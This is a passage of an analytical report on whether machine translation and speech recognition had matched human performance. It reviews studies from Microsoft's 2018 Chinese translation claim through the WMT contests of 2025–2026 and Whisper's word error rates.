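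When the professionals judged meaning, their preference depended on how much text they saw. On single sentences, they preferred the machine translation in 103 cases and the human one in 86, which is not a significant difference. On whole articles, they preferred the human translation in 104 cases and the machine one in 74, a significant difference. When they judged the quality of the English, they preferred the human translation on both sentences (106 to 66) and articles (99 to 44).

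The two results need to be compared directly, because the fact that only one was significant doesn't by itself show that context made a difference. Leaving out ties, the human share rose from 46% to 58%. If the judgments were independent, a change that large would occur by chance only about once in eighty tries. They weren't fully independent, since a handful of people made all of them, and only two translators' sentence ratings for meaning were usable. Agreement between raters was also low. Still, the articles contained the kind of mistakes that Läubli and colleagues had expected. In a six-sentence story about an app, the human called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", each of which might pass in a sentence by itself.

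The other paper, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018), examined where the Chinese test sentences came from. Half had started as English news, which translators had put into Chinese for the competition, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text. The paper measured this by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, and the ratio was 13% higher in the original Chinese than in the translated Chinese.

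Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank translations of 49 articles one sentence at a time, in order, with the neighboring sentences visible. The human translation ranked significantly higher on text originally written in Chinese, while the machine ranked slightly but not significantly higher on text originally written in English. They then reanalyzed Microsoft's own ratings and found that the human advantage was significant there too when they kept only the text originally written in Chinese.

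The professionals also saw a larger difference between the human and machine translations than the bilinguals did. On the scale that Toral and colleagues used to combine the rankings, the gap was 1.05 points for the professionals and 0.38 for the bilinguals, and only the professionals' gap was significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13 for the bilinguals (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Neither figure is high, and with only two professionals and three bilinguals, personal taste could explain much of the difference between the groups.

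For the translation milestone, it isn't obvious that the professionals' verdict should count for more. Professionals notice subtle mistakes that other bilinguals miss, but an untrained translator would presumably make many of them too. Translating the app's name inconsistently is a different kind of mistake, because any bilingual person who read the whole article would keep the name the same.

Toral and colleagues also found problems with the human translations. One that Microsoft had commissioned contained the phrase "Take a look of" in a sentence about a library's architecture, and others left words out. Toral and colleagues suspected that the translators were inexperienced or had lightly corrected machine output. If so, the claim of parity with professionals was weaker than it looked, but the test was closer to the one in the survey. It would also mean that the machine lost to rather amateurish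 human work when the text was originally written in Chinese. However, this is only a suspicion, and their examples come from the half of the test that was originally written in English.

Toral and colleagues thank Hassan for commenting on their paper before publication, and both groups credit Microsoft with making its data public. A longer paper by Läubli, Toral and others, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), combined the two lines of criticism and added an error count, which was significantly lower for the professional translations of the same Chinese news than for the machine translations.

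### Whether the tests were big enough

Graham, Haddow and Koehn raised the problem of small tests in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2020). They recommended that researchers calculate the necessary sample size beforehand and leave out source text that is itself a translation.

Microsoft's figures show why this matters. The scores of 69.0 and 68.5 come from three rounds of rating on one sample of sentences. Hassan and colleagues also tested three other samples, with a little over 600 ratings per version in each. The human translation scored higher than all three research systems on every one of them, though never significantly. Averaged over those samples, it was about 0.07 standard deviations ahead of the system that had scored 69.0. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, a test needs roughly

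n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.07² ≈ 3,200

independent ratings per version. With 600, the chance is below one in four. A gap of 0.07 is small, and for the milestone it could easily fall within "about as well". It is large enough that the data don't establish equality with professionals.

### CUBBITT and the answer to the critics

CUBBITT, built mainly at Charles University in Prague, won the English–Czech contest at WMT in 2018. Judges who saw single sentences rated its translations significantly higher than those the organizers had ordered from a professional agency. Popel and colleagues designed a second test to address the objections to Microsoft's claim. They checked that the result held regardless of the articles' original language, showed raters the surrounding text, and recruited both professional translators and untrained people with excellent English. Fifteen raters gave 7,824 scores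 on 53 articles, without knowing which translations were human. They scored adequacy (how well the meaning is preserved), fluency (how natural the Czech is) and overall quality.

The table shows the share of sentences on which each version scored higher. The rest were ties.

| Raters | Quality rated | CUBBITT higher | Agency higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professionals | Adequacy | 52% | 26% |
| Non-professionals | Fluency | 26% | 48% |
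| Non-professionals | Overall | 41% | 38% |
| Professionals | Adequacy | 49% | 33% |
| Professionals | Fluency | 23% | 64% |
| Professionals | Overall | 32% | 56% |

Every difference is significant except the non-professionals' overall rating. So even with context, professionals and non-professionals both rated CUBBITT better than the agency at conveying the meaning. The professionals preferred the agency overall because they gave more weight to style. A preference for style matters less when CUBBITT is compared with an untrained bilingual, whose own Czech may be stiff.

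This is the best evidence from the period that machines had met something like the milestone, at least for Czech news. It has two weaknesses. CUBBITT made mistakes from ignoring the surrounding text in 11.7% of sentences, against 5.2% for the agency. And much of its lead in adequacy came from the agency's translators adding or leaving out information, which a translator may do on purpose. At WMT in 2019, the organizers told the agency not to do this and showed raters the context. CUBBITT was again the best machine system, but it scored 86.9 against 91.2 for the human translation. Raters there judged only overall quality, so the result couldn't confirm or refute the lead in adequacy.

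Popel and colleagues also showed people 100 separate sentences and asked whether a person or a machine had translated each. Nine of the 15 participants who saw CUBBITT's translations, including three professional translators, could not reliably tell, compared with one of the 16 who saw Google Translate's. "Could not reliably tell" is a loose description, because it included a participant who was right 61% of the time.

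### English to German in 2019

The strongest claim at WMT in 2019 was for English to German, where judges rated Facebook's system significantly above the professional human translation. Antonio Toral reexamined this and two other results in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020). He objected that the judges saw too little context, were not skilled enough, and in some cases compared the output with a reference translation instead of the source. After rerunning the evaluation without these problems, he rejected the claims of parity for English to Russian and German to English. For English to German, he rejected the claim that the system was better than a person, but not the claim of parity.

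That result is notable because it comes from one of the people who had criticized Microsoft's claim in detail. It covers only news translation in one direction, between two closely related languages with a great deal of training data.

### Experts marking errors

By 2020, hurried crowd workers rating translations on a slider could no longer reliably distinguish the best systems from human translators. An alternative is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a professional translator marks each error in a translation and records its type and severity. The score is the total penalty, so lower is better. A major error commonly adds five points and a minor one adds one.

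Suppose a French newspaper writes *La banque a relevé ses taux jeudi, mais moins que prévu* ("The bank raised its rates on Thursday, but less than expected"), and a machine translates this as "The bank has raised its rates on Tuesday, but less than expected." In direct assessment, two raters like the smooth English and give it 90 and 85, while a third notices the wrong day and gives it 50. The average is 75, so if each rater also averages 75 over all sentences, this translation counts as ordinary.

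In MQM, the expert marks "Tuesday" as a major error of meaning and "has raised" as a minor error of grammar, for a total of six penalty points. A clumsier translation with the right day and one awkward phrase would get one point. The first two slider raters might well have preferred the translation with the wrong day.

Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google applied MQM on a large scale in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). Professional translators who could see the whole document marked errors in the output of the top WMT 2020 systems for English to German and Chinese to English. Their ranking differed substantially from WMT's slider-based ranking, and they clearly preferred the human translations. The study covers newer systems and more text than Toral's, so it is evidence against reading his German result as general parity with professionals.

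For the survey's comparison with an amateur, somebody would have to put translations by untrained bilinguals through the same process.

### Was the milestone met before 2021?

There is a reasonable case that it was. In Czech and German, two separate teams had come close enough to professional agencies that skeptics needed professional raters and whole documents to find a difference, and in one case still found none. An untrained bilingual would presumably do worse than an agency. The two teams used essentially the same method, which doesn't depend on the language. Popel and colleagues got similar gains in BLEU from their training technique in French and Polish. Back-translation needs only ordinary text in the target language, which is plentiful for contracts, emails and novels as well as news. With a year and a large budget, a leading lab could have repeated the work for many more languages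 and types of text.

The first objection to the claims of human parity is that researchers had tested so little. The results that survived scrutiny were for news translated from English into two European languages. Human translators were still ahead for Chinese, and none of these studies included Arabic, the survey's third example of a hard language. News is also a favorable test for machine translation because it is edited and plentiful. Within news, CUBBITT seemed to do best on business and politics and worst on entertainment and art, though 53 articles are too few to be sure. Chat messages and fiction depend more than news on the preceding text.

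The lenient case rests mostly on the assumption that an untrained bilingual is clearly worse than an agency, and the only direct comparison with bilingual people, Google's in 2016, found the machine worse. That result was out of date by 2020, when systems were much better than Google's first one. They still translated mostly sentence by sentence, though, and an amateur who can see the whole page avoids some of their worst mistakes. The milestone was not met before 2021 on the strict reading. On the lenient reading it probably was for news in the best-resourced European languages, but for "most types of text" it depends on whether a lab in 2020 could have built systems that used context within a year. In 2018 Läubli and colleagues had expected that to take new training data, new models and new automatic measures.

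## Language models compared with bilingual people

By 2020 the best translation systems had come close to professional agencies on news in a few European languages, but most of them still translated one sentence at a time. Large language models removed that limit. In 2025 they beat professional translations in most of the language pairs for which the annual WMT contest had a human version, including English to Czech and English to Chinese. The survey's milestone instead compares machines with a fluent bilingual who is unskilled at translation, and the contest did not test such people. The case that machines have met the milestone therefore depends on how such a person would do against professionals.

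### How a language model translates

A user types an instruction such as "Translate this letter into Czech", pastes in the letter, and the model continues the text. The model's training text includes some writing in two languages, such as bilingual websites, language textbooks and forum posts that explain a phrase. After an instruction to translate and an English letter, the most likely continuation is the same letter in Czech. Developers further train the model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it translates the letter instead of replying to it.

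A language model still produces the translation one piece at a time, but it processes the instruction, the source and the translation so far as one sequence, so the source can be a whole document. Microsoft's 2018 system translated an app's name three different ways in the news story that exposed the system's errors. A language model can keep the name consistent because its input includes the sentences it has already translated.

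Language models don't always keep the paragraph breaks when they translate a whole document in one go. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate whole documents, and switched to one paragraph at a time when a model failed to keep the breaks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept them 97% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%. Anthropic's Claude 4 kept them 68% of the time, and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 only 27%.

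Because the instruction is part of the input, a user can also ask for a formal tone or supply a list of required terms. WMT (2026) announced that its newest contest would test this and count ignoring an instruction as a translation error. One possible instruction was to preserve the writer's emotional style, including stretched-out words like "yuhuuuuuu".

A language model can also revise its own draft. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam system that repeatedly refines a translation and keeps every version. Language models then compare the versions two at a time, and the one with the most votes becomes the final translation. On the 2025 test texts, comparing versions in pairs clearly beat scoring each one separately.

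Many newer models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out lengthy reasoning before the final answer. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Hunyuan team at the Chinese company Tencent, gives automatic scores for translations of the 2026 WMT texts. Thinking raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 83.7 to 92.6 out of 100, and Qwen3.8-Max from 86.9 to 91.3. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the two language models that gave those scores, so it partly graded its own translations. When an unrelated model was the judge, thinking still raised scores, by 4.3 points for DeepSeek and 2.2 for Qwen.

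Language models can also make translations worse by revising them. *In the Blind* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an editor of translations that were expected to be mostly correct, supplying it with alternatives and automatic quality scores. With two loosely worded prompts, the model rewrote more than 99% of the documents and lost some of their specific content. Of 154 translations that were initially in the wrong language, 21 were still in the wrong language after one prompt and 24 after the other. Only a third prompt, which named the target language and required minimal edits, produced translations that preserved the content better than the unedited ones.

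### The WMT contest up to 2025

The WMT organizers described language models as "Here but Not Quite There Yet" in the title of their 2023 annual report. In the 2024 title, they wrote that the era of language models had arrived but translation was "Not Solved Yet". In 2025, nearly all of the 36 outside teams used a language model, usually a publicly available one that they had trained further for translation.

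Kocmi and colleagues made the 2025 test deliberately hard. For English, they collected opinion pieces, social media threads, YouTube clips and a piece of amateur fiction. They used software to estimate which of the news, social media and speech documents would be hardest for machines, and kept those. Professional agencies then produced the human translations.

This design also largely removed the risk that a language model had seen the test during training. The news dated from February 2025 and the English story from April 2025, and the agencies translated everything specially for the contest. The Japanese fiction was from 1938 and 1942, so models may well have seen the original, but the professional translation from Japanese still beat every machine.

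For most language pairs, the raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), which combines the scoring slider of earlier contests with the error marking of MQM. A rater reads a translation in the context of its document, marks each error as minor or major, and then scores the paragraph from 0 to 100 with the errors still highlighted.

The table compares the human translation with the best machine translation for eleven language pairs. It leaves out two pairs that were scored with MQM penalties and two that involve languages with very little training data.

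| Direction | Professional translation | Best machine | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 84.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | Algharb | 88.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 |
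| English to Russian | 70.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 |

In nine of the 15 language pairs with a human translation, at least one machine was significantly better than the human translation. The best machines tied with the human in one pair (English to Korean), and the human beat every machine in the other five. Five years earlier, professional raters in *Experts, Errors, and Context* had ranked the human translations first by a large margin.

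Machines did better than the agencies in all three directions involving Czech. A single annotator made all the ratings for English to Czech and Czech to German, so those two results could partly reflect one person's taste. Seven people rated Czech to Ukrainian, and three machines did better in that direction.

Ten machines beat the agency's translation from English into Chinese. The winner, Algharb, is a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), built on an open model from Alibaba. The 39 raters were professional translators or linguists, not crowd workers, but they agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23. From Japanese into Chinese, the professional translation was better than every machine, with an average penalty of 3.5 points against 4.4 for Gemini.

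GPT-4.1's Arabic translation was significantly worse than the professional one, but only by 1.5 points out of 100, so most people would say it did "about as well". The result is hard to apply to the milestone because the test asked for Egyptian Arabic, the everyday dialect. Many systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and several scored below 4. Nearly all Arabic news and contracts are in Modern Standard Arabic, so a system could fail this test badly and still translate most types of Arabic text well. GPT-4.1's score is evidence of skill in Egyptian Arabic, which most of its competitors couldn't or didn't produce.

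### How good were the human translations?

A machine may beat a human translation only because the human translation is poor. Kocmi and colleagues warn that their human translations may contain errors, and that agencies edit such work less thoroughly than sworn or published translations. Different agencies handled different languages, so some of the variation in the table may come from the agencies. The Russian translation looks especially weak. Eight machines were significantly better than it, and two language models the organizers used as judges also gave it the lowest score of any human translation.

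The same language models gave the human Icelandic translation the next-lowest score, but human raters scored it almost ten points above the best machine translation. So a low score from a language model doesn't show that a human translation is bad.

A translation researcher checked the official ratings for Serbian by hand and found that the annotators had sometimes missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. The researcher then re-rated nine versions of each of 40 documents, marking both errors and unusually idiomatic passages. Gemini still clearly beat the human translator, with higher scores and fewer errors. The human version was more idiomatic, with about 4.2% of its words in such passages, compared with about 3.5% for Gemini. The most idiomatic version, at 5.7%, came from a mid-ranking system that also made many grammatical mistakes.

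As with Microsoft's 2018 test, weak human translations undermine claims about professionals more than claims that the milestone was met. The machines' losses in languages such as Estonian and Icelandic may also be due to especially good translation agencies, which might have beaten an amateur too.

### The 2026 contest and automatic judges

In 2026 the WMT organizers changed how they used human translators and raters. They encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of starting from scratch, and planned to have no human translation for many language pairs. Raters were to compare several translations side by side, a method developed in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). These choices are sensible for ranking machines, but they make it harder to learn how machines compare with unaided people, because a corrected machine translation is still partly machine output.

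Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used a language model to rank the entries before the human ratings came out. Translations that people made by correcting machine output came first or second in all six language pairs that had them, including English to Czech and English to Egyptian Arabic. Translations that people wrote from scratch ranked 13.3 on average across seven pairs. Czech to German had both kinds, and the corrected translation came first while the one written from scratch came fifteenth.

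Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. The corrected translations may be more polished, or the judge may favor text that stays close to the source's structure, as machine translations usually do, and penalize a human translator's freer choices. The Icelandic case from 2025 makes the second explanation more plausible, and a ranking like this can't show that machines translate better than people.

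Automatic scores can mislead even when they only compare machines. In 2025, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in every human-rated language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human raters ranked it lower in most of those pairs, quite possibly because Tencent had trained it to do well on similar scores. For Egyptian Arabic, they gave it 3.2 out of 100. The developer Cohere reports in *North Small Translate* (2026) that older automatic measures no longer match human ratings well, and uses a strong language model as the judge instead.

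Human raters are not very reliable either. In a test for *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators who had specialized in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points. Given two translations of the same text, they preferred the same one as a panel of experts only 55% of the time on average. With raters like these, a contest needs many paragraphs to separate a machine from a person, and a tie in a small contest is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

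### Junior translators in place of amateurs

In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), Yan and colleagues compared the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023 with junior, medium and senior translators from one company. They asked the model for a translation as an ordinary user would. For most language directions, they collected three human translations at each level. They couldn't find enough translators between Chinese and Hindi, so that pair had no juniors.

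A later version of the study, *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024), explains the translator levels. A junior translator might be a graduate student of the target language with a year or two in the industry. A senior translator needed at least ten years' experience and near-perfect scores on quarterly assessments. The researchers also banned the translators from using machine translation or GPT models, because they had found that translators now rely on them heavily.

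A junior translator has studied the language and translated for pay. A bilingual person who has done neither should usually make more errors, especially errors that training corrects, such as copying the word order of the source or choosing the first meaning in the dictionary. A model that translates as well as junior translators is therefore probably at least as good as most untrained bilinguals on the same texts.

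Some bilingual amateurs may translate better than a graduate student or junior translator. The survey's amateur is fluent in both languages, and a graduate student may not be. A person who grew up speaking Russian at home and English at school may catch irony or slang that a student of Russian misses. Knowledge of the subject can matter even more, since a bilingual nurse may translate a discharge letter better than a junior translator who has to look up half the terms. The comparison also included only three junior translators per direction, so one careless translator could change the result.

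Neither Yan and colleagues nor WMT included fluent people with no training in translation. Yan and colleagues included relatively inexperienced translators but covered few languages. WMT covers many languages and gets its human translations from agencies. It could test the milestone much more directly by paying a few fluent, untrained people in each language to translate the same documents without help, and entering their translations alongside the machines'.

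Google's 2016 test used bilingual people, but its system was so much weaker than the models of 2025 that the result is weak evidence of how those models compare with bilingual people.

### Most types of text

The official WMT ranking averages over types of text, so a machine can beat a human translation overall and still lose on one type. The top scores for English to Chinese were 98 for fiction, 92 for social media, 88 for news and 84 for speech. For English to Czech, they were 96, 87, 90 and 88. Speech probably scored low because the machines worked from automatic transcripts full of recognition mistakes, a problem the translation milestone doesn't include.

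The high scores for fiction are surprising because literature is reputed to be the type of text where professional translators are hardest to replace. Kocmi and colleagues caution that they had too few stories to select the fiction for difficulty, and that raters who look for errors may give high marks to an error-free translation even if it loses the author's voice or is dull to read. The English fiction was also just two chapters of one amateur story, which is very different from a literary novel.

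These results show that machines can translate simple fiction with few errors. A publisher could still think that a professional makes a better book. That preference matters less for the milestone, because an untrained bilingual person usually can't reproduce an author's voice either.

The WMT organizers chose types of text that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, which rules out most contracts and medical papers. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) partly fills this gap by testing seven systems on health information about the pandemic. Their BLEU scores for translation from English ranged from 48 to 53 for Chinese and from 28 to 33 for Arabic. The Arabic translations weren't necessarily worse, because BLEU counts matching words and Arabic words take many forms. From GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.4, the score rose by one point for Arabic and fell by two and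 a half for Chinese. Either translation of this kind of text has stopped improving, or BLEU no longer measures the improvement.

An untrained bilingual would also do poorly against a language model on legal and medical text. Most people who speak Arabic and English don't know the Arabic for "indemnify" or "contraindication", but both terms probably appear many times in a language model's training data. I expect machines to beat amateurs by more on such text than on email, though this is an inference rather than a test result.

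Translation models make more mistakes in everyday use than contest averages suggest. When Tencent checked its previous model on 5,000 real-world texts, it found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of the translations, and missing or added content in 21%. The company reports that its new model cuts the share with missing or added content by 74%, which would leave about 5.5%. Both models are much smaller than the leading ones, and no bilingual people translated the same texts for comparison.

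Averages also hide rare disasters. Suppose a machine scores 92 on 99 paragraphs and 0 on one that it skips entirely, while a bilingual person scores 88 on all 100. The machine's average is

(99 × 92 + 0) / 100 ≈ 91

so it wins by three points. The statistical test that WMT uses wouldn't raise an alarm either. It ranks the differences by size, and the skipped paragraph can contribute at most 100 of the 5,050 rank points, or 2%. For a newsletter, most readers would be right to choose the machine. If the missing paragraph was the one about the dosage, they would be better off with the bilingual.

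### When machines met the milestone

On the strict reading, these studies don't show that machines have met the translation milestone. Showing that would require public tests against untrained bilinguals, across most types of text and most popular languages. The WMT results come closest to covering the languages, and Yan and colleagues come closest to the required comparison with untrained bilinguals. On that evidence, the strict date is the end of 2026 at the earliest. It may stay unsettled for lack of a suitable test, now that WMT is using fewer unaided human translations.

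On the lenient reading, machines met the milestone in 2024 or 2025. The main evidence is WMT's 2025 results, in which machines beat professional translators in English to Czech and English to Chinese and came within two points of them in a difficult form of Arabic. The range includes 2024 to allow for the time a lab needs to build such a system.

The main objection to this conclusion is that a careful amateur with plenty of time translates better than the agencies WMT hired. That may be true of some amateurs and agencies, but the objection works only if it is true for most of the languages in the contest.

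The aggregate forecast from 2016 gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2024, the first year of the lenient range. Even if a strict test were not passed until 2030, that would still be earlier than 2031, the respondents' median date for a 90% chance.

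## Transcribing accented speech in noise as well as a typical listener

Speech researchers have given ordinary people and machines the same tests, which translation researchers mostly haven't done. In several such tests since 2024, OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper has made about as many errors as the listeners, or fewer, with background noise. The tests rarely combine noise with a range of accents, as the transcription milestone does. People still seem to do better in echoing rooms and when several people talk at once.

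### Word error rate

Nearly every test reports the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with a correct one, called the reference, using as few edits as possible. With S substituted, D deleted and I inserted words, and N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A doctor might say "Tell him he should not drive home after the operation", which has ten words. The table shows three imperfect transcripts.

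| Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Tell him he should not drive home after his operation | 1 substitution | 10% |
| Tell him he should drive home after the operation | 1 deletion | 10% |
| Tell him that he should not drive home after operation | 1 insertion, 1 deletion | 20% |

The second transcript's mistake could get someone killed, but its word error rate (WER) is the same as that of the first, whose mistake nobody would notice. The third transcript is also harmless, yet it has the highest WER. A machine could therefore match a person's WER while making more dangerous mistakes.

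The score also depends on which differences the program ignores. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) standardized spelling and formatting before counting errors in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced Whisper. This cut the WER on some test sets by up to half, but they warned that their rules might suit Whisper's style better than other systems'. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), who tested dictation products in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, instead counted "seven" as an error if the user wanted "7". The difference between a rate of 7% on one test and 5% on another may therefore come entirely from the scoring rules. The best evidence comes from tests that score people and machines on the same recordings in the same way.

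### Recognizers in two parts, and the telephone tests

For decades a recognizer had two main parts. An acoustic model estimated how well each slice of sound fitted each speech sound, and a pronunciation dictionary linked speech sounds to words. A language model estimated how likely a sequence of words was, regardless of the sound. Given the audio *X*, the recognizer searched for the words *W* with the highest product

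P(X|W) × P(W)

The second factor helps with accents. When a New Zealander says "I feel better", an acoustic model trained on American speech may match the vowel more closely to "bitter". Suppose the sound fits "bitter" three times as well, but the language model gives "I feel better" thirty times the probability of "I feel bitter". The recognizer then scores "better" ten times as high and transcribes it correctly.

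Microsoft's 2016 system was a late and elaborate version of this design that combined the results of several neural acoustic models and several neural language models. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) tested it on two sets of recorded American telephone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The system's error rate was 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. The paper came out in October 2016, less than four months after the first survey closed.

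In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), published a few months later, George Saon's team at IBM disputed Microsoft's claim. IBM's system had word error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome, lower than those of both Microsoft's system and Microsoft's transcribers. But when IBM asked expert transcribers for high-quality transcripts of the same material, their error rate on Switchboard was only 5.1%. Microsoft had instead taken its human figure from its routine commercial transcription, in which one person types and a second corrects. IBM therefore concluded that neither company's system had reached human parity.

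The dispute is about how careful a professional transcriber has to be. It matters little for the milestone, because a typical listener would presumably have made more errors than either group of transcribers. These results don't meet the milestone because the recordings were too easy to transcribe. Microsoft's *Human Parity in Speech Recognition* describes Switchboard as "high signal-to-noise speech between strangers", and Microsoft listed noisy recordings and distant microphones among the harder problems it still wanted to solve. Each caller also had a separate line, so the system never had to separate two voices. The calls have no pub-like background noise and little variety of accent.

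The systems had also been trained on the kind of speech in the test, while the people hadn't. Radford and colleagues illustrate the problem with LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. In 2015 a recognizer called Deep Speech 2 made 5.3% errors on its clean test set, against 5.8% for people, and its developers suspected that there was little room for improvement on clean read speech. Within seven years the best rate was 1.4%. Yet recognizers trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a person on other recordings. A person's score gives some indication of how they would do elsewhere because they had no special training for the test, but a machine's score after training on hundreds of hours of similar audiobooks does not.

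### One network trained on the web

By 2020 engineers were replacing the separate parts with a single network that turns sound into text. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 picks a letter or a blank for each slice of sound, without using the letters it picked for other slices. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) notes that recognizers of this type are prone to linguistic mistakes, and in heavy noise wav2vec can produce gibberish. A transducer, such as Nvidia's Parakeet, moves through the audio in order but also uses the text it has written so far. Whisper is an encoder and decoder with attention, like a translation system, so it can use any part of the audio at each step.

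OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. It processes sound in 30-second windows. Every hundredth of a second, a program measures the sound's strength in each of 80 frequency bands, which gives a grid of 3,000 by 80 numbers for each window. The encoder processes this grid, and the decoder writes the transcript in word fragments. Before the first word, the decoder writes a marker for the language and another for the task, either transcription or translation into English. If it detects no speech, it writes a marker for that instead. It can also mark when each phrase starts and ends, so in a long recording the next window can begin where the last complete phrase ended.

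Radford and colleagues chose an ordinary design because they wanted to test the effect of the training data. They collected 680,000 hours of audio from the web that already came with transcripts. Of this, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours paired speech in other languages with English text. Training on transcripts that nobody has checked is called weak supervision. The researchers did try to remove transcripts written by other speech recognizers, using signs such as text entirely in capitals or without commas.

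Varied training audio seems to have made Whisper robust, and *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review of the field, gives the same explanation. On LibriSpeech's clean recordings, one version of wav2vec 2.0 and the largest Whisper model both had an error rate of 2.7%. Across thirteen other English test sets, wav2vec averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Even allowing for different scoring, Whisper's 13.8% on the Switchboard calls was worse than Microsoft's 5.8% six years earlier, but Microsoft had built its system for such calls, while OpenAI hadn't trained Whisper on any of the test collections.

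More data eventually stopped helping much in English. A medium-sized Whisper averaged a word error rate of 30.5% with 3,405 hours of training audio, 10.9% with 54,486 hours, and 9.9% with the full set, so the last twelvefold increase removed only one error per hundred words. Radford and colleagues suggested that Whisper might be approaching human accuracy, but thought it might instead need longer training or a larger network. Accuracy in other languages kept improving for longer, but remained much lower in those with little training data.

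"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" compared Whisper with five transcription services on 25 recordings of broadcasts, phone and internet calls, and meetings. The service that gave its transcribers computer assistance had a word error rate 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's. The four purely human services were better than Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point. Levermore based his verdict on this comparison, but few of the recordings would have been as hard to hear as a conversation in a pub.

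### Invented text

Whisper's decoder is a language model guided by audio. When the audio is faint or absent, the decoder can still produce plausible text. Early versions added guesses at speakers' names, because many transcripts on the web include names that nobody says aloud. OpenAI fixed this by training Whisper a little more on transcripts without speakers' names.

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues still found phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said in about 1% of the transcripts they checked. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), giving Whisper an introductory text so that it keeps every "um" often also makes it add words that aren't in the audio.

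Whisper can also get stuck and repeat itself. On de Oliveira and colleagues' noisy and artificially cleaned recordings, its lowest word accuracy was −2061%. Word accuracy is one minus the WER, so the WER was 2161%, which would be about 430 errors in a 20-word recording. One such failure can distort an average over dozens of recordings, so the researchers counted every accuracy below zero as zero. That is reasonable for comparing typical performance, but it hides a kind of failure that human listeners don't have.

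WER counts an invented word the same as a missing one. If a listener leaves five inaudible words blank and Whisper fills them with plausible wrong words, the listener makes five deletions and Whisper makes five substitutions, so their scores are equal. But only the listener's transcript shows the reader that something is missing. For a medical note, many people would prefer that transcript even if its WER were somewhat higher. The milestone's wording, "as well as a typical human", doesn't specify whether this difference counts.

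### Speech-capable language models

Many newer recognizers connect an audio encoder to a large language model. The encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers in the format the language model uses for pieces of text, and the model processes them with an instruction such as "Transcribe this meeting". The model's knowledge of names and subjects can then help with unclear words. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR both work this way.

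Results so far are good but not a large advance. *PAREDA* (2026), which tested recognizers on discussions of language-processing research in several English accents, found Phi-4 more robust than OpenAI's hosted Whisper, but CrisperWhisper, a retrained version of Whisper, did better than both. In October and November 2026, Mansoor and colleagues streamed English dictations to eleven recognizers. The reader, a member of the team, deliberately switched between American, South Asian, British and Irish English. In a quiet room, error rates were 6.9% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, 7.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, and 8.3% for a copy of Whisper that the researchers ran themselves. These rates look high partly because the transcripts were scored against the scripts, and the reader departed from those in 4.2% of words.

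The systems differed much more when the reader whispered. Gemini had an error rate of 5.0% and GPT-Live-Transcribe 8.8%, but Zoom's recognizer, which had been level with GPT-Live-Transcribe in normal speech, had 34.7%. Most of its errors were missing words. This kind of failure can occur when a speech detector removes apparent silence before the audio reaches the recognizer. When the researchers added such a detector to their own Whisper setup, the error rate on whispers rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. The researchers work for a company in the dictation business, and one reader can't represent all speakers. Still, their result shows why a bad experience with one product is weak evidence about the milestone, which depends on what the best labs could do.

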